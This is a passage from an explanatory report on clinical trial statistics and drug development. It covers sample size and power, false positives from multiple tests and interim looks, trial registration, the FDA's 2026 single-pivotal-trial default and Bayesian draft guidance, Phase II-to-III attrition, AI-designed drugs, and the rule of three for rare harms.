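Even a fair trial can mislead, either by appearing to show an effect when the drug does nothing or by missing a real effect. The false-positive rate is the probability of the first error when the drug does nothing. Power is the probability that a trial detects an effect of a stated size if the effect is real.

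Statisticians limit false positives with the p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug did nothing. They usually require it to be below 5%, counting differences in either direction. A drug with no effect therefore has a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial and the same chance of appearing harmful. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), another draft guidance, gives 80% or 90% as the conventional levels of power.

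If a share *p*₁ of patients on placebo will have an event, and a share *p*₂ on the drug, the number of patients needed in each arm is approximately:

*n* = (*a* + *b*)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *a* is 1.96 for a 5% false-positive rate, and *b* is 0.84 for 80% power or 1.28 for 90%. Both come from the bell curve. Suppose researchers expect the drug to cut events from 10% to 8%. For 80% power:

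- (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.85
- 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.1636
- (0.10 − 0.08)² = 0.0004
- 7.85 × 0.1636 ÷ 0.0004 = about 3,200 patients per arm

The same calculation for other effects gives:

| Events on placebo and on the drug | Patients per arm, 80% power | Patients per arm, 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 7% | 1,350 | 1,800 |
| 10% and 8% | 3,200 | 4,300 |
| 10% and 9% | 13,500 | 18,100 |

Halving the expected benefit roughly quadruples the number of patients needed, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. This tempts sponsors to assume a large benefit. If they enrol 3,200 patients per arm expecting 8% but the true figure is 9%, the trial has only about a 28% chance of detecting the drug's benefit.

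A trial also needs more patients if some stop treatment. If a fifth of those on the drug stop early and get no benefit, the event rate falls only to 8.4%, and the trial needs about 5,100 patients per arm instead of 3,200. With blood pressure as the endpoint, researchers could detect a 5-point difference with only about 140 patients per arm, assuming a standard deviation of 15. Surrogate endpoints are attractive because they require far fewer patients, but a trial just large enough to show that a drug lowers blood pressure is usually too small to show whether it prevents strokes.

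### Counting events instead of patients

In many trials of heart disease and cancer, researchers compare how long patients go without an event. They summarize the result as a hazard ratio, the rate of events among treated patients divided by the rate in the control group. A hazard ratio of 0.8 means the event rate is 20% lower in treated patients.

The power of such a trial depends mainly on the number of events. If only six of 10,000 patients have a stroke, two on the drug and four on placebo, the difference could easily be due to chance, and adding another 10,000 patients without strokes would hardly change that. With two equal groups, the number of events needed is about 4(*a* + *b*)² divided by the square of the natural logarithm of the hazard ratio. For a hazard ratio of 0.8 and 80% power, that is 4 × 7.85 ÷ 0.0498, or about 630 events.

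If 4.5% of patients have an event each year, the researchers need about 14,000 patient-years of follow-up to observe 630 events. They could plan to follow 7,000 patients for two years or 3,500 for four, but the trial ends when the 630th event occurs, whatever the date. The two designs have the same power only if the drug's effect is constant over time. If the drug takes a year to start working, the longer trial is much more likely to succeed.

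### How false positives multiply

The 5% limit applies to one test, done once. If researchers test ten unrelated endpoints of a useless drug, each at the 5% level, they have a 40% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95¹⁰). With 20 endpoints the chance is 64%. If the endpoints are related, the chance is lower but still well above 5%.

One solution is to divide the 5% among the endpoints, so that each of ten endpoints has to reach 0.5%. Another is to rank them in advance and test each one only if all those before it succeeded. Researchers can then test each endpoint at the full 5%, but the first failure ends the formal testing, even if the next endpoint is death and the difference between the groups looks impressive.

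Subgroups raise the same problem. ISIS-2, a trial in more than 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks, found in 1988 that aspirin clearly reduced deaths. The investigators also divided the patients by star sign to show how little a subgroup result can mean. Aspirin appeared slightly harmful for people born under Gemini or Libra.

This sort of result is very likely even when a drug works equally well in everyone. Suppose a trial has 90% power to show that such a drug works, and researchers split the patients into ten equal subgroups. The chance that the drug appears useless or harmful in at least one subgroup is about 81%. The FDA's Bayesian draft describes a way to reduce the problem by moving each subgroup's estimate towards the overall result. Statisticians used this method to compare regions of the world in a large trial of the diabetes drug liraglutide.

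### Looking at results early

In a four-year trial, somebody should check the results before the end, in case the drug is killing people or is so effective that continuing to give placebo would be wrong. But each check is another chance to be misled. If researchers look at the results five times, at equal intervals, and stop the first time the p-value falls below 5%, a useless drug has about a 14% chance of producing a difference that appears real. (Five separate trials would have a 23% chance, but here each look includes the data from the earlier ones.)

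To keep the total at 5%, statisticians set a stricter limit for each look, called a stopping boundary. These are two common boundaries for five looks:

| Share of the data collected | Pocock: stop if the p-value is below | O'Brien–Fleming: stop if the p-value is below |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 40% | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 60% | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 80% | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 100% | 0.016 | 0.041 |

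Most researchers prefer the O'Brien–Fleming stopping rule, because it makes stopping very difficult while there is little data and keeps the threshold for the final test close to the usual 5%. A related method, called alpha spending, lets them change the number and timing of interim analyses without exceeding the false-positive rate set for the whole trial.

Trials that stop early for benefit tend to exaggerate it. With 90% power and the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, a trial can stop at 40% of the data only if the observed benefit is nearly 1.6 times the benefit the researchers had planned for. Some drugs really are that good, but others only look that good early on by chance. Stopping early also leaves less information about side effects.

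The people running a trial should not see these interim results, because they might treat patients differently or change the plan. An independent data monitoring committee of doctors and statisticians reviews them and advises the sponsor. Crossing a boundary does not automatically stop the trial. The committee might reasonably advise continuing if the benefit was in a minor endpoint and a worrying side effect had appeared.

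Committees usually need less evidence to stop for harm than for benefit, since patients shouldn't have to die to prove that a drug is dangerous. The CAST investigators had planned to test only for benefit, but their monitoring committee added a boundary for harm. Committees may also stop a trial for futility, when it has little chance of succeeding.

### Registration

These rules don't help if researchers can change the primary endpoint after seeing the results. To prevent that, researchers record the endpoint and the planned number of patients in a public registry before the trial begins. The United States opened its registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, and in 2005 leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that had not been registered in advance.

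In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Kaplan and Irvin examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary endpoint, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onward.

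The timing alone doesn't prove that registration caused the fall. Standard treatment for heart disease had improved, which left less room for new drugs to help, and 55 trials is a small sample. But Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If their investigators had been free to choose the endpoint afterwards, the reported success rate might have been about the same as before. Registration therefore probably explains a good part of the fall.

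Registries are less useful when results arrive late. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) reviewed studies linked to new drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that the average time to post results publicly exceeded the one-year legal limit.

### One trial or two

Even a registered trial with proper boundaries gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of appearing to work. The FDA traditionally required two successful trials, which reduces the chance to 0.025 × 0.025, or 1 in 1,600. The statute refers to "investigations", which regulators generally took to mean at least two. Since 1997, the FDA has also been able to accept one trial with confirmatory evidence.

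The figure of 1 in 1,600 applies only if the company runs just two trials. If it runs four trials of a useless drug, the chance that at least two succeed is about 1 in 280. The FDA therefore says in its draft on effectiveness that it will consider all relevant trials, and that a well-run trial showing no effect could raise doubts about successful ones.

A second trial also gives some protection against errors not caused by chance, such as a hospital recording its data badly. The FDA notes that two identical trials may share a flaw, and that two different ones can be more convincing. For example, a company could test a diabetes drug alongside diet and exercise in one trial, and in patients already taking two or three other drugs in another.

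However, a single larger trial can rule out chance just as well with fewer patients in total. For a drug that cuts events from 10% to 8%, two trials with 90% power each need about 8,600 patients per arm in total and have an 81% chance of both succeeding. A single trial with the same chance of success and the same combined false-positive rate of 1 in 1,600 would need about 6,900 per arm. But the company would have to meet a much stricter limit on false positives than the usual one.

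### The FDA's new default

In February 2026, two FDA leaders, Prasad and Makary, announced that one trial with confirmatory evidence would become the agency's default requirement. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026), they argued that requiring two trials made sense when companies tested substances with little idea of how they worked. Researchers can now often show that a drug reaches its target and changes the biology of the disease. Prasad and Makary put the cost of a pivotal trial, one meant to support approval, at $30 million to $150 million, and predicted that the change would cause a surge in drug development. They also thought reviewers would examine a single trial more carefully. The agency could still ask for a second trial if a drug's mechanism was unclear or its effect was on a surrogate endpoint.

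The change is smaller than it sounds. BioPharma Dive reported that more than half of the 49 new medicines approved in 2020 had only one pivotal trial, and Kaplan found that approvals since 2017 had most often rested on a single study. BioCentury's *FDA’s prosaic single-trial default standard* (2026) likewise suggested that the announcement put a name to what the FDA was already doing.

Some critics objected mainly to how the leaders had made the decision. In *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), former FDA official Peter Pitts asked whether the leaders had consulted anyone else and said that a two-page opinion piece was no substitute for a detailed explanation. Richard Pazdur, who had led the agency's cancer centre for years, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the policy and the way it was announced were among his reasons for leaving.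 Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, found the scientific factors in the opinion piece reasonable but wanted more detail. An unnamed industry expert worried that the United States could become a testing ground for drugs that other countries would not yet accept.

The FDA published the details as a draft in June and took comments until September 22. A company can rely on one ordinary trial if it also has strong confirmatory evidence, which the FDA generally expects to come from other well-controlled trials. The maker of the blood pressure drug might point to trials of approved drugs that work the same way, although relying on another company's data can raise legal problems. Without such evidence, the company needs a "highly persuasive" trial, preferably with an endpoint such as death or permanent disability. The early research that justified the trial may then be enough confirmatory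 evidence.

This is stricter than the February article, in which Prasad and Makary listed animal models and knowledge of a drug's mechanism among the possible kinds of confirmation. In the draft, the FDA mentions evidence about mechanism mainly as an example of flexibility, such as when a single faulty gene causes the disease. That caution is justified, because encainide and flecainide affected the heartbeat as doctors expected but still killed people.

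The draft is less clear about how persuasive a single trial has to be. The FDA says the usual 2.5% limit may be too lenient for a drug that had little chance of working beforehand, because a positive result is then less likely to be true. It also says it may accept a higher limit in some cases, such as for a rare and fatal disease. The law firm Arnold & Porter suggested in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) that companies ask for examples of when a stricter or a higher limit would apply. It also thought the draft might shift the burden onto the FDA to justify requiring a second trial.

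According to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*, Makary had argued that one trial could have the same statistical power as two. The calculation above supports this, but only for a larger trial with a stricter limit. If the FDA accepts a single trial at the usual 2.5%, useless drugs will pass 40 times as often as under the two-trial rule, unless the confirmatory evidence stops them. The new default is reasonable for large trials that count deaths or strokes. CAST, a single trial, revealed more about those drugs than any number of trials measuring extra heartbeats could have. For a small trial with a surrogate endpoint, the case for requiring a second trial is still strong.

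### Bayesian methods

Reviewers normally weigh confirmatory evidence separately from the trial's statistical analysis. In a Bayesian analysis, researchers can include it directly. They use it to set a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible effect of the drug, and then update the prior with the trial's results to obtain a posterior. The trial might count as a success if the posterior probability that the drug works is above 97.5%, for example.

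Suppose an earlier trial suggested that the blood pressure drug lowers pressure by 6 points, with a standard error of 3. In a small new trial, pressure falls by 3 points, with a standard error of 2. On its own, the new trial fails, because a drug with no effect would do at least this well 6.7% of the time. If the researchers use the earlier result as their prior, the combined estimate is 3.9 points, the probability that the drug works is 99%, and the trial succeeds. If they start with a sceptical prior, centred on no effect but equally wide, the probability is 89% and the trial fails.

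The FDA issued its draft on these methods in January 2026, but it had already accepted some analyses that used them. In 2022 it approved Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections, after a Phase III trial whose main analysis included data from Phase II. The FDA expects the methods to be especially useful in trials for children and people with rare diseases, where there are few patients to enrol. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) emphasizes that companies still have to justify their priors and define success in advance.

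The main disagreement is about false positives. In the example, if the drug did nothing, the analysis with the favourable prior would still give a positive result about 15% of the time. The researchers could raise the required probability until that rate fell to 2.5%, but then the earlier trial would no longer help. The FDA's draft suggests controlling the false-positive rate when the prior contains little information, and relying on the posterior probability when the prior accurately summarizes earlier evidence.

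The statistician Frank Harrell welcomed the draft in *Implications of the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance* (2026), partly because the FDA had for the first time proposed purely Bayesian ways of judging a trial's design. A post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), expressed more concern because the draft's first approach is to control the traditional false-positive rate. The trade group BIO asked the FDA to state more clearly when it will expect companies to control that rate, according to RAPS. Companies need to know this before they enrol anyone, because the blood pressure drug in the example would pass under one approach and fail under the other.

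## Deciding whether a drug goes on to the next phase

A Phase III trial is so expensive that a company needs a good reason to start one. That reason has to come mainly from Phase II, which rarely includes more than a few hundred patients. Fewer than a third of drugs get past Phase II, and many of those fail in Phase III.

### What Phase II has to provide

The company first has to choose a dose. Phase I showed which doses of the blood pressure drug people tolerate, but not which dose works best in patients. In Phase II, researchers might randomly assign 250 patients to placebo or to 5, 10, 20 or 40 mg a day, with 50 patients in each group. Suppose blood pressure falls by 1, 4, 7 and 8 points more on the four doses than on placebo. The difference between any two groups has a standard error of 3 points, so the averages alone can't show whether 40 mg works better than 20 mg. Researchers therefore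 often fit a curve through the results from all the groups to estimate the dose above which blood pressure falls little further. They also compare side effects. If 2 patients become dizzy on 20 mg and 8 on 40 mg, 20 mg is probably the better choice.

The trial must also give some evidence that the drug works, though not proof. Companies often accept a 10% chance that a useless drug will pass, instead of the 2.5% usual in Phase III. This keeps the trial small, and Phase III should identify the useless drugs that pass.

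Finally, the likely benefit must justify the cost. If Phase III costs $100 million and a successful drug would earn $400 million, the company needs at least a 25% chance of success to break even. A drug that works can still fail this test, for example if it is no better than a cheap tablet that doctors already prescribe. Companies should set their criteria before they see the results. They might decide to start Phase III if the drug lowers pressure by at least 5 points, drop it if the reduction is less than 2, and run another trial if the result falls in between.

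### Stopping early for failure

In Phase II cancer trials, researchers often give everyone the new drug and count how many patients' tumours shrink. If the drug is useless, they want to find out after treating as few people as possible. In 1989 the statistician Richard Simon published a two-stage design for this purpose.

Suppose tumours shrink in 10% of patients on existing treatments, and a new drug would be worth pursuing if the figure were 30%. For a false-positive rate of at most 5% and power of at least 80%, Simon's design works as follows:

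1. Treat 10 patients. If the tumour shrinks in none or only one of them, stop.
2. Otherwise, treat 19 more.
3. Continue developing the drug if tumours shrink in at least 6 of the 29.

If 10% of patients respond to a drug, the chance that at most one of the first 10 responds, which stops the trial, is 0.9¹⁰ + 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or 74%. The table gives the chances for drugs with other response rates.

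| Patients whose tumours would shrink | Chance of stopping after 10 patients | Chance that the drug passes | Average number of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74% | 5% | 15 |
| 15% | 54% | 20% | 19 |
| 20% | 38% | 43% | 22 |
| 30% | 15% | 81% | 26 |

A single-stage trial would need 25 patients whether or not the drug worked. Simon's design therefore gives a useless drug to 10 fewer people on average, but needs a slightly larger trial when the drug works.

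Its weakness is that the 10% benchmark comes from past patients. If the new patients are fitter, the old treatment might shrink tumours in 15% of them. A new drug that is no better than the old one would then have a 20% chance of passing instead of 5%. A randomized control group would solve this, but the trial would need roughly 90 patients to meet the same error limits.

### How many drugs get through

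According to a study by the trade group BIO, 52% of the drug programmes in Phase I between 2011 and 2020 went on to Phase II. 29% of those in Phase II went on to Phase III, and 58% of those in Phase III led to a marketing application. Regulators approved 91% of the applications. Multiplying the four rates gives a 7.9% chance that a drug entering Phase I will reach the market.

These rates reflect companies' finances and business decisions as well as whether drugs work. A programme counts as a Phase II success if the company starts Phase III, and as a failure if the company runs out of money or decides the market is too crowded.

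Other researchers have produced very different figures:

| Study | Period | What the researchers counted | Phase I to approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIO | 2011–2020 | Each use of each drug, multiplying the rates for each phase | 7.9% |
| Norstella | 2014–2023 | Success rates for each phase, multiplied | 6.7% |
| Wong and colleagues | 2000–2015 | Each use of each drug, following it from phase to phase | 13.8% |
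| Wong and colleagues | 2000–2015 | Only the lead use of each drug | 21.6% |
| Schuhmacher and colleagues | 2006–2022 | First approvals per active ingredient at 18 large companies | 14.3% |

*Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) uses records of more than 185,000 trials. When Wong and colleagues multiplied the success rates of the phases together, as earlier researchers had, they got an overall rate of 6.9% from the same records, half their main estimate. The difference comes from trials missing from the database. Suppose 10 drugs enter Phase II and 4 go on to Phase III, but the database lacks the Phase II trials of 2 of those 4. Counting only recorded transitions gives 2 out of 8, or 25%. Wong and colleagues assumed that a drug in Phase III must have passed Phase II, so they would fill in the missing trials and get 4 out of 10, or 40%.

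Filling the gaps is sensible, but it can recover only the missing trials that a drug passed. If a drug failed in an unrecorded trial, there is no later trial from which to infer the missing one, so the true rate may be somewhat below 13.8%. The method also counts a phase that the company deliberately skipped as one that the drug passed.

The success rate also depends on what counts as one attempt. If a company tests a drug for five cancers and gets approval for one, the rate is 20% per use but 100% per drug. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) doesn't use phase rates. It divides each company's first approvals by the number of active ingredients the company had tested. The companies' rates ranged from 8% to 23% and averaged 14.3%. Pooling all the companies gives 274 approvals for 2,092 ingredients, or 13.1%. The ratio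 is only approximate because some of the drugs were still in trials when the period ended, and others had entered trials before it began.

The 6.7% figure comes from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, which gives success rates of 47%, 28%, 55% and 92% for the four steps. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, the longer analysis behind it, puts a new drug's chance of approval at 19.1% for blood diseases, 4.7% for cancer and 4.5% for respiratory diseases. For a company planning a single drug, the figure for its disease is more useful than an average across all diseases.

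More recent data show no clear improvement. The IQVIA Institute's *Stabilization and improvement seen in multiple key biopharma R&D metrics* reported better Phase III success rates in 2024, but Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled Programs*, found that success rates across the industry did not change in 2025. Development also slowed, partly because the gap between successive trials grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). Estimates for the latest year are also uncertain, since a stalled drug may not yet count as a failure.

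### Why a promising result is often wrong

A company that sees a positive Phase II result wants to know how likely it is that the drug works. That probability depends on both the false-positive rate, which is the chance that an ineffective drug gets a positive result, and the share of drugs entering Phase II that work. Bayes' rule combines the two.

Suppose 1,000 drugs enter Phase II and 15% of them work. The trials have 80% power and a 10% false-positive rate.

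- Of the 150 drugs that work, 80% pass: 120
- Of the 850 that don't, 10% pass: 85
- Share of passing drugs that work: 120 ÷ 205 = 59%

About two in five of the drugs that pass are therefore useless, even though every trial was honest and well run. If only 5% of the drugs entering Phase II worked, 70% of those that passed would be useless. If instead the trials compared patients against a poor historical benchmark, and 20% of useless drugs passed as in the cancer example, 59% of the drugs that passed would be useless.

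Phase III starts with a higher share of drugs that work. *A modelling framework for improved design and decision-making in drug development* also points out that choosing which drugs to continue changes the odds in the next trial. If Phase III has 90% power and a 2.5% false-positive rate, 108 of the 120 drugs that work pass, along with about 2 of the 85 that don't. The share of drugs that work rises from 15% initially to 59% at the start of Phase III and 98% among those that pass.

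In this example, 54% of the drugs in Phase III succeed, close to the real rates of 55% and 58%. The example shows that a company can lose nearly half its drugs in Phase III without having made any avoidable mistakes in Phase II. The match doesn't confirm the assumptions, since other numbers would also fit.

### Why effects shrink on retesting

Even when a drug works, its Phase II results usually overestimate its effect. This is again due to regression to the mean, but here the company is selecting drugs, not patients, for high results, and some of those results were high partly by chance.

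Suppose the blood pressure drug really lowers pressure by 4 points, and the company measures its effect with a standard error of 3 points. To pass at a 10% false-positive rate, the drug needs a measured effect of at least 3.8 points, which it has about a 52% chance of getting. If many companies tested identical drugs this way, the average measured effect among those that passed would be 6.3 points, over 50% higher than the true effect.

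This mistake carries over into Phase III. A company that believed the effect was 6.3 points would plan for about 120 patients per arm to get 90% power. If the true effect were 4 points, that trial would have only a 54% chance of success. The company can reduce the risk by planning for a smaller effect than it observed, or for the smallest effect that would matter to patients.

Some effects also shrink because the later trial is a harder test. It may last a year instead of eight weeks, or measure survival instead of tumour size.

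### Three drugs that disappointed in Phase III

The FDA's *22 Case Studies Where Phase 2 and Phase 3 Trials Had Divergent Results* (2017) describes drugs, vaccines and devices that looked promising until they were tested in a larger trial. The larger trials failed to confirm effectiveness in 14 cases, safety in one, and both in seven. Two products increased the problem they were supposed to prevent. The FDA picked the cases from a larger pool to illustrate the value of Phase 3, so they can't show how often such reversals happen. BioPharma Dive pointed out that the report appeared while several critics of the FDA's approval standards were rumoured to be candidates to lead the agency.

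Roche tested bitopertin as a treatment for schizophrenia symptoms such as social withdrawal and lack of motivation. The Phase II trial was randomized, double-blind and fairly large, with more than 320 patients at 66 sites. After eight weeks, symptoms had fallen by 25% compared with placebo. Roche then began three Phase III trials, which together followed more than 1,800 patients for a year or longer. Two of them found no significant benefit. The FDA, quoted by RAPS, concluded that the short-term results "were not associated with a long-term benefit". That may be right, but the Phase II result could also have been a false positive, and we can't tell from the trials which explanation is correct.

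Brivanib, a liver cancer drug from Bristol-Myers Squibb, had weaker evidence. In one group of 55 Phase II patients, tumours shrank in four and stayed about the same size in 24. Some tumours grow slowly without treatment, and there was no control group, so nobody could tell how many of those 24 patients the drug had helped. In Phase III, more than 1,100 patients received either brivanib or the existing drug, sorafenib. Brivanib did act against tumours, but median survival was 9.5 months on brivanib and 9.9 on sorafenib, and brivanib had worse side effects.

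A skin patch containing capsaicin, the substance that makes chilli peppers hot, already had FDA approval for nerve pain after shingles. Its maker, NeurogesX, hoped it would also relieve nerve pain caused by HIV. Most of the 12 patients in a small pilot study reported much less pain, but they knew they were getting capsaicin. The company then ran two similar randomized trials with about 800 patients in all. The control patch contained just enough capsaicin to irritate the skin, so patients couldn't easily guess which patch they had. One trial found significant pain relief and the other didn't, and in 2012 the FDA's advisers agreed that there wasn't substantial evidence of a benefit.

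The patch is a good reason to be cautious about the FDA's new default of requiring only one trial. If NeurogesX had run only the successful trial, it could have offered the patch's approval for shingles pain as confirmatory evidence.

### What improves the odds

Bayes' rule suggests that companies could do better by starting with better candidates, such as drugs whose targets have genetic support. For example, some people are born with a faulty version of PCSK9, a protein that helps keep cholesterol in the blood, and they have low cholesterol and few heart attacks. This suggested that a drug blocking the protein would prevent heart attacks, and trials later showed that it did. In 2024 Minikel and colleagues estimated that drugs with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase I to approval as drugs without it. In the example above, doubling the share of drugs that work from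 15% to 30% would increase the share of positive results that are real from 59% to 77%. Genetic evidence is less reliable as a guide to the size of the benefit, because a variant acts from birth, while a patient may not start taking a drug until 60.

Companies can also use a biomarker, such as a mutation in the tumour, to select patients who are likely to respond. Wong and colleagues estimated success rates of 10.3% for programmes that selected patients this way and 5.5% for those that didn't. Most of the evidence came from cancer, and part of the difference probably arose because researchers have biomarkers mainly for diseases they already understand well. The advantage disappeared when Wong and colleagues also included trials evaluating new biomarkers.

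Measurements in early trials can also show whether a drug reaches its target and has the expected biological effect. *Challenges and potential of using digital biomarkers in healthcare and clinical trials* credits such measurements with raising Pfizer's Phase II success rate from 19% to 53%. The company may have changed other things at the same time, such as which diseases it worked on, so the measurements may not account for all of the improvement.

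Better dose finding also helps, because if a company tests only one dose in Phase II and it fails, nobody knows whether the drug was ineffective or the dose was too low. A wrong dose can also cause problems later, when the company applies for approval. Sacks and colleagues reported in 2014 that the FDA had turned down half of 302 new drug applications at the first attempt, and that doubts about the dose were a factor in 16% of those rejections.

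Researchers have also trained computer models to predict which drugs will succeed. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*, a 2026 review, describes one that scored 0.78 to 0.81 at predicting approval, meaning it would rank a drug that won approval above one that didn't about 80% of the time. But its best predictors included the sponsor's track record, which may reflect the company more than the drug.

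### Drugs designed with AI

AI has so far improved results in Phase I but not in Phase II. Roland compared small companies' programmes that had used AI, mostly to design the molecule, with similar companies' programmes that had not. The AI programmes succeeded 75% of the time in Phase I, well above the others, but at about the same rate as the others in Phase II. Too few AI programmes had reached Phase III to analyse.

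*Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, gives similar success rates for an earlier group of drugs, nearly 90% in Phase I and about 40% in Phase II. The 40% comes from a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues, in which four of ten drugs succeeded. With so few drugs, the true rate could be from 12% to 74%.

The review also reports an objection from Bender and colleagues, who argue that most of these drugs act on familiar biology, where safety problems are less likely. In that case, the choice of target may explain the Phase I results better than the use of AI. Roland reasonably argues in AI's favour that if AI were only getting weak drugs through Phase I, more of them should fail in Phase II, and they don't. If a 75% rate in Phase I held across the industry and Norstella's later rates stayed the same, the overall chance of approval would rise from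 6.7% to 10.6%. That would be a substantial gain, but most drugs would still fail because they didn't help patients enough.

Rentosertib is a more ambitious test, because Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target and to design the molecule. In a 2025 trial of 71 patients with a disease that scars the lungs, those on the highest dose could breathe out 98 ml more air after 12 weeks, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 ml less. But only 18 patients took that dose. Phase II results like this often shrink, so a larger trial will have to show whether the benefit is real.

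### Trials that combine phases

Companies can save time by running Phases II and III as a single trial, often called a seamless trial, because they don't have to design a new trial and recruit new hospitals between phases. Researchers might start with three doses and placebo, choose the best dose at an interim analysis, and continue with only that dose and placebo.

The HEALEY trial combines Phases II and III for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. It is also a platform trial, in which several drugs share hospitals and placebo patients. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* (2025) reports that about 160 people took part in testing each of the first drugs. In the paper's financial model, the combined trial takes 3.1 years, compared with 6.7 years for separate trials.

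For each drug, about 120 patients receive the drug and 40 receive placebo. If researchers pool the placebo patients from four drugs, they can compare each drug with 160 people instead of 40, which cuts the standard error by about a third. Giving placebo to only a quarter of participants also makes it easier to recruit people with a fatal disease, since most of them want the drug.

A seamless trial needs a statistical correction because the researchers choose a dose after seeing some of the results. Suppose three doses of the blood pressure drug each lower pressure by 4 points. With 50 patients in each group, the dose that looks best will appear to lower it by 5.8 points on average. If researchers then add 100 patients to that group and 100 to placebo and combine all the data, the estimate will still be 0.6 points too high. Statisticians can correct for this if the protocol states in advance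 how the researchers will choose the dose.

Losing the pause between phases is harder to make up for. After an ordinary Phase II trial, the company can study the results for months, discuss them with the FDA and change the endpoint or the type of patient. In a seamless trial, it has to make most of those decisions before it knows much about the drug. The company also loses an independent second test, which is how researchers discovered the problem with the capsaicin patch.

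Cancer researchers have gone furthest in shortening the sequence. *FDA 2025 Cancer Drug Approvals* found that for 9 of the 16 cancer drugs approved that year, the main trial had only one arm, and that only two drugs had gone through a traditional randomized, double-blind trial. Relying on a single-arm trial is defensible when tumours shrink in most patients and tumours of that kind almost never shrink on their own. But brivanib's results suggest that a modest effect on tumours is weak evidence of longer survival.

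Combining phases makes the most sense when the disease is serious, the endpoint is well established and researchers already have a good idea of the dose. If they are still unsure of the dose or which patients to treat, separate trials are usually worth the extra time.

### What a high failure rate means

In *Need for NAMs* (new approach methodologies, such as organ chips), Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) reviewed evidence on drug failures going back to 1963 and found that the failure rate in human trials had stayed between about 80% and 91%. They see the failures as a sign that testing before human trials is inadequate. Several of them work for groups that oppose animal experiments or for companies that sell alternatives.

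A critic, Groenen, replied that the failures might instead reflect poor decisions during clinical development, or an economic balance in which companies keep taking risks as long as the successes pay for them. *Six decades of evidence*, a response to Groenen, says that biological problems accounted for about 77% of reported failures and that the evidence doesn't support Groenen's explanations. It doesn't claim that the failures have a single cause.

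The failure rate alone can't settle this dispute. Suppose two companies each test 100 drugs in people and win approval for 10, so both have a 90% failure rate. At the first, only 11 of the drugs worked, so the trials rejected just one useful drug, and the laboratory research before them was poor. At the second, 50 worked, so the trials rejected 40 useful drugs.

To tell them apart, researchers would have to know whether the abandoned drugs worked, and companies rarely test a drug again after dropping it. One exception is olaparib, an ovarian cancer drug that AstraZeneca decided in 2011 not to take into Phase III. The company changed course after a new analysis showed a larger benefit in women with mutations in the BRCA genes, and the FDA approved the drug in 2014.

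In Norstella's data, the Phase I success rate fell from over 75% in 2006–08 to below 40% in the most recent three-year period, and success rates in Phases II and III fell as well. Smietana, Siatkowski and Møller, in *Trends in clinical success rates* (2016), suggested that more failures in Phase I could be a good sign, because companies might be examining drugs more thoroughly before running expensive trials. If so, the drugs that survived Phase I should have done better in Phases II and III.

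Norstella's explanation is that companies are taking on harder diseases and facing more competition. This is plausible, so a steady failure rate doesn't prove that laboratory research has made no progress. A company that gets better at predicting success may use that ability to attempt riskier drugs.

The most useful evidence would come from measuring, in every Phase II trial, whether the drug reached its target and had the intended biological effect. If it did both but patients did not improve, the theory of the disease was probably wrong, and better laboratory research might have shown this sooner. If the drug never reached its target, the trial tested the wrong dose or a poor molecule, and the theory may still be right.

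## Why trials before approval miss rare and delayed harms

Suppose 3,000 people have taken the blood pressure drug by the time its maker applies for approval, and none of them has had liver failure. The drug could still cause liver failure in 1 of every 10,000 people who take it, because at that rate a group of 3,000 would most likely have no cases. If doctors later prescribed the drug to 2 million patients, it would cause liver failure in about 200 of them.

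### The rule of three

If a drug harms a share *p* of the people who take it, the chance that one person is unharmed is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* people are all unharmed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In a trial where 3,000 people take the drug, the chance that a harm affecting 1 in 1,000 doesn't appear is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or 5%, so investigators have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a harm affecting 1 in 10,000, they have only a 26% chance.

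After a trial, investigators usually need the reverse calculation. They have seen no cases and want to know how common the harm could still be, so they look for the rate that would leave only a 5% chance of seeing none:

- (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05
- Taking natural logarithms, *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0
- When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* = 3 ÷ *n*

Under the rule of three, if no event occurs among *n* people, the true rate is below about 3 divided by *n*, with 95% confidence. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting a series of operations without a death, provided the series has more than 30 patients. It works equally well in tests for rare failures of AI models.

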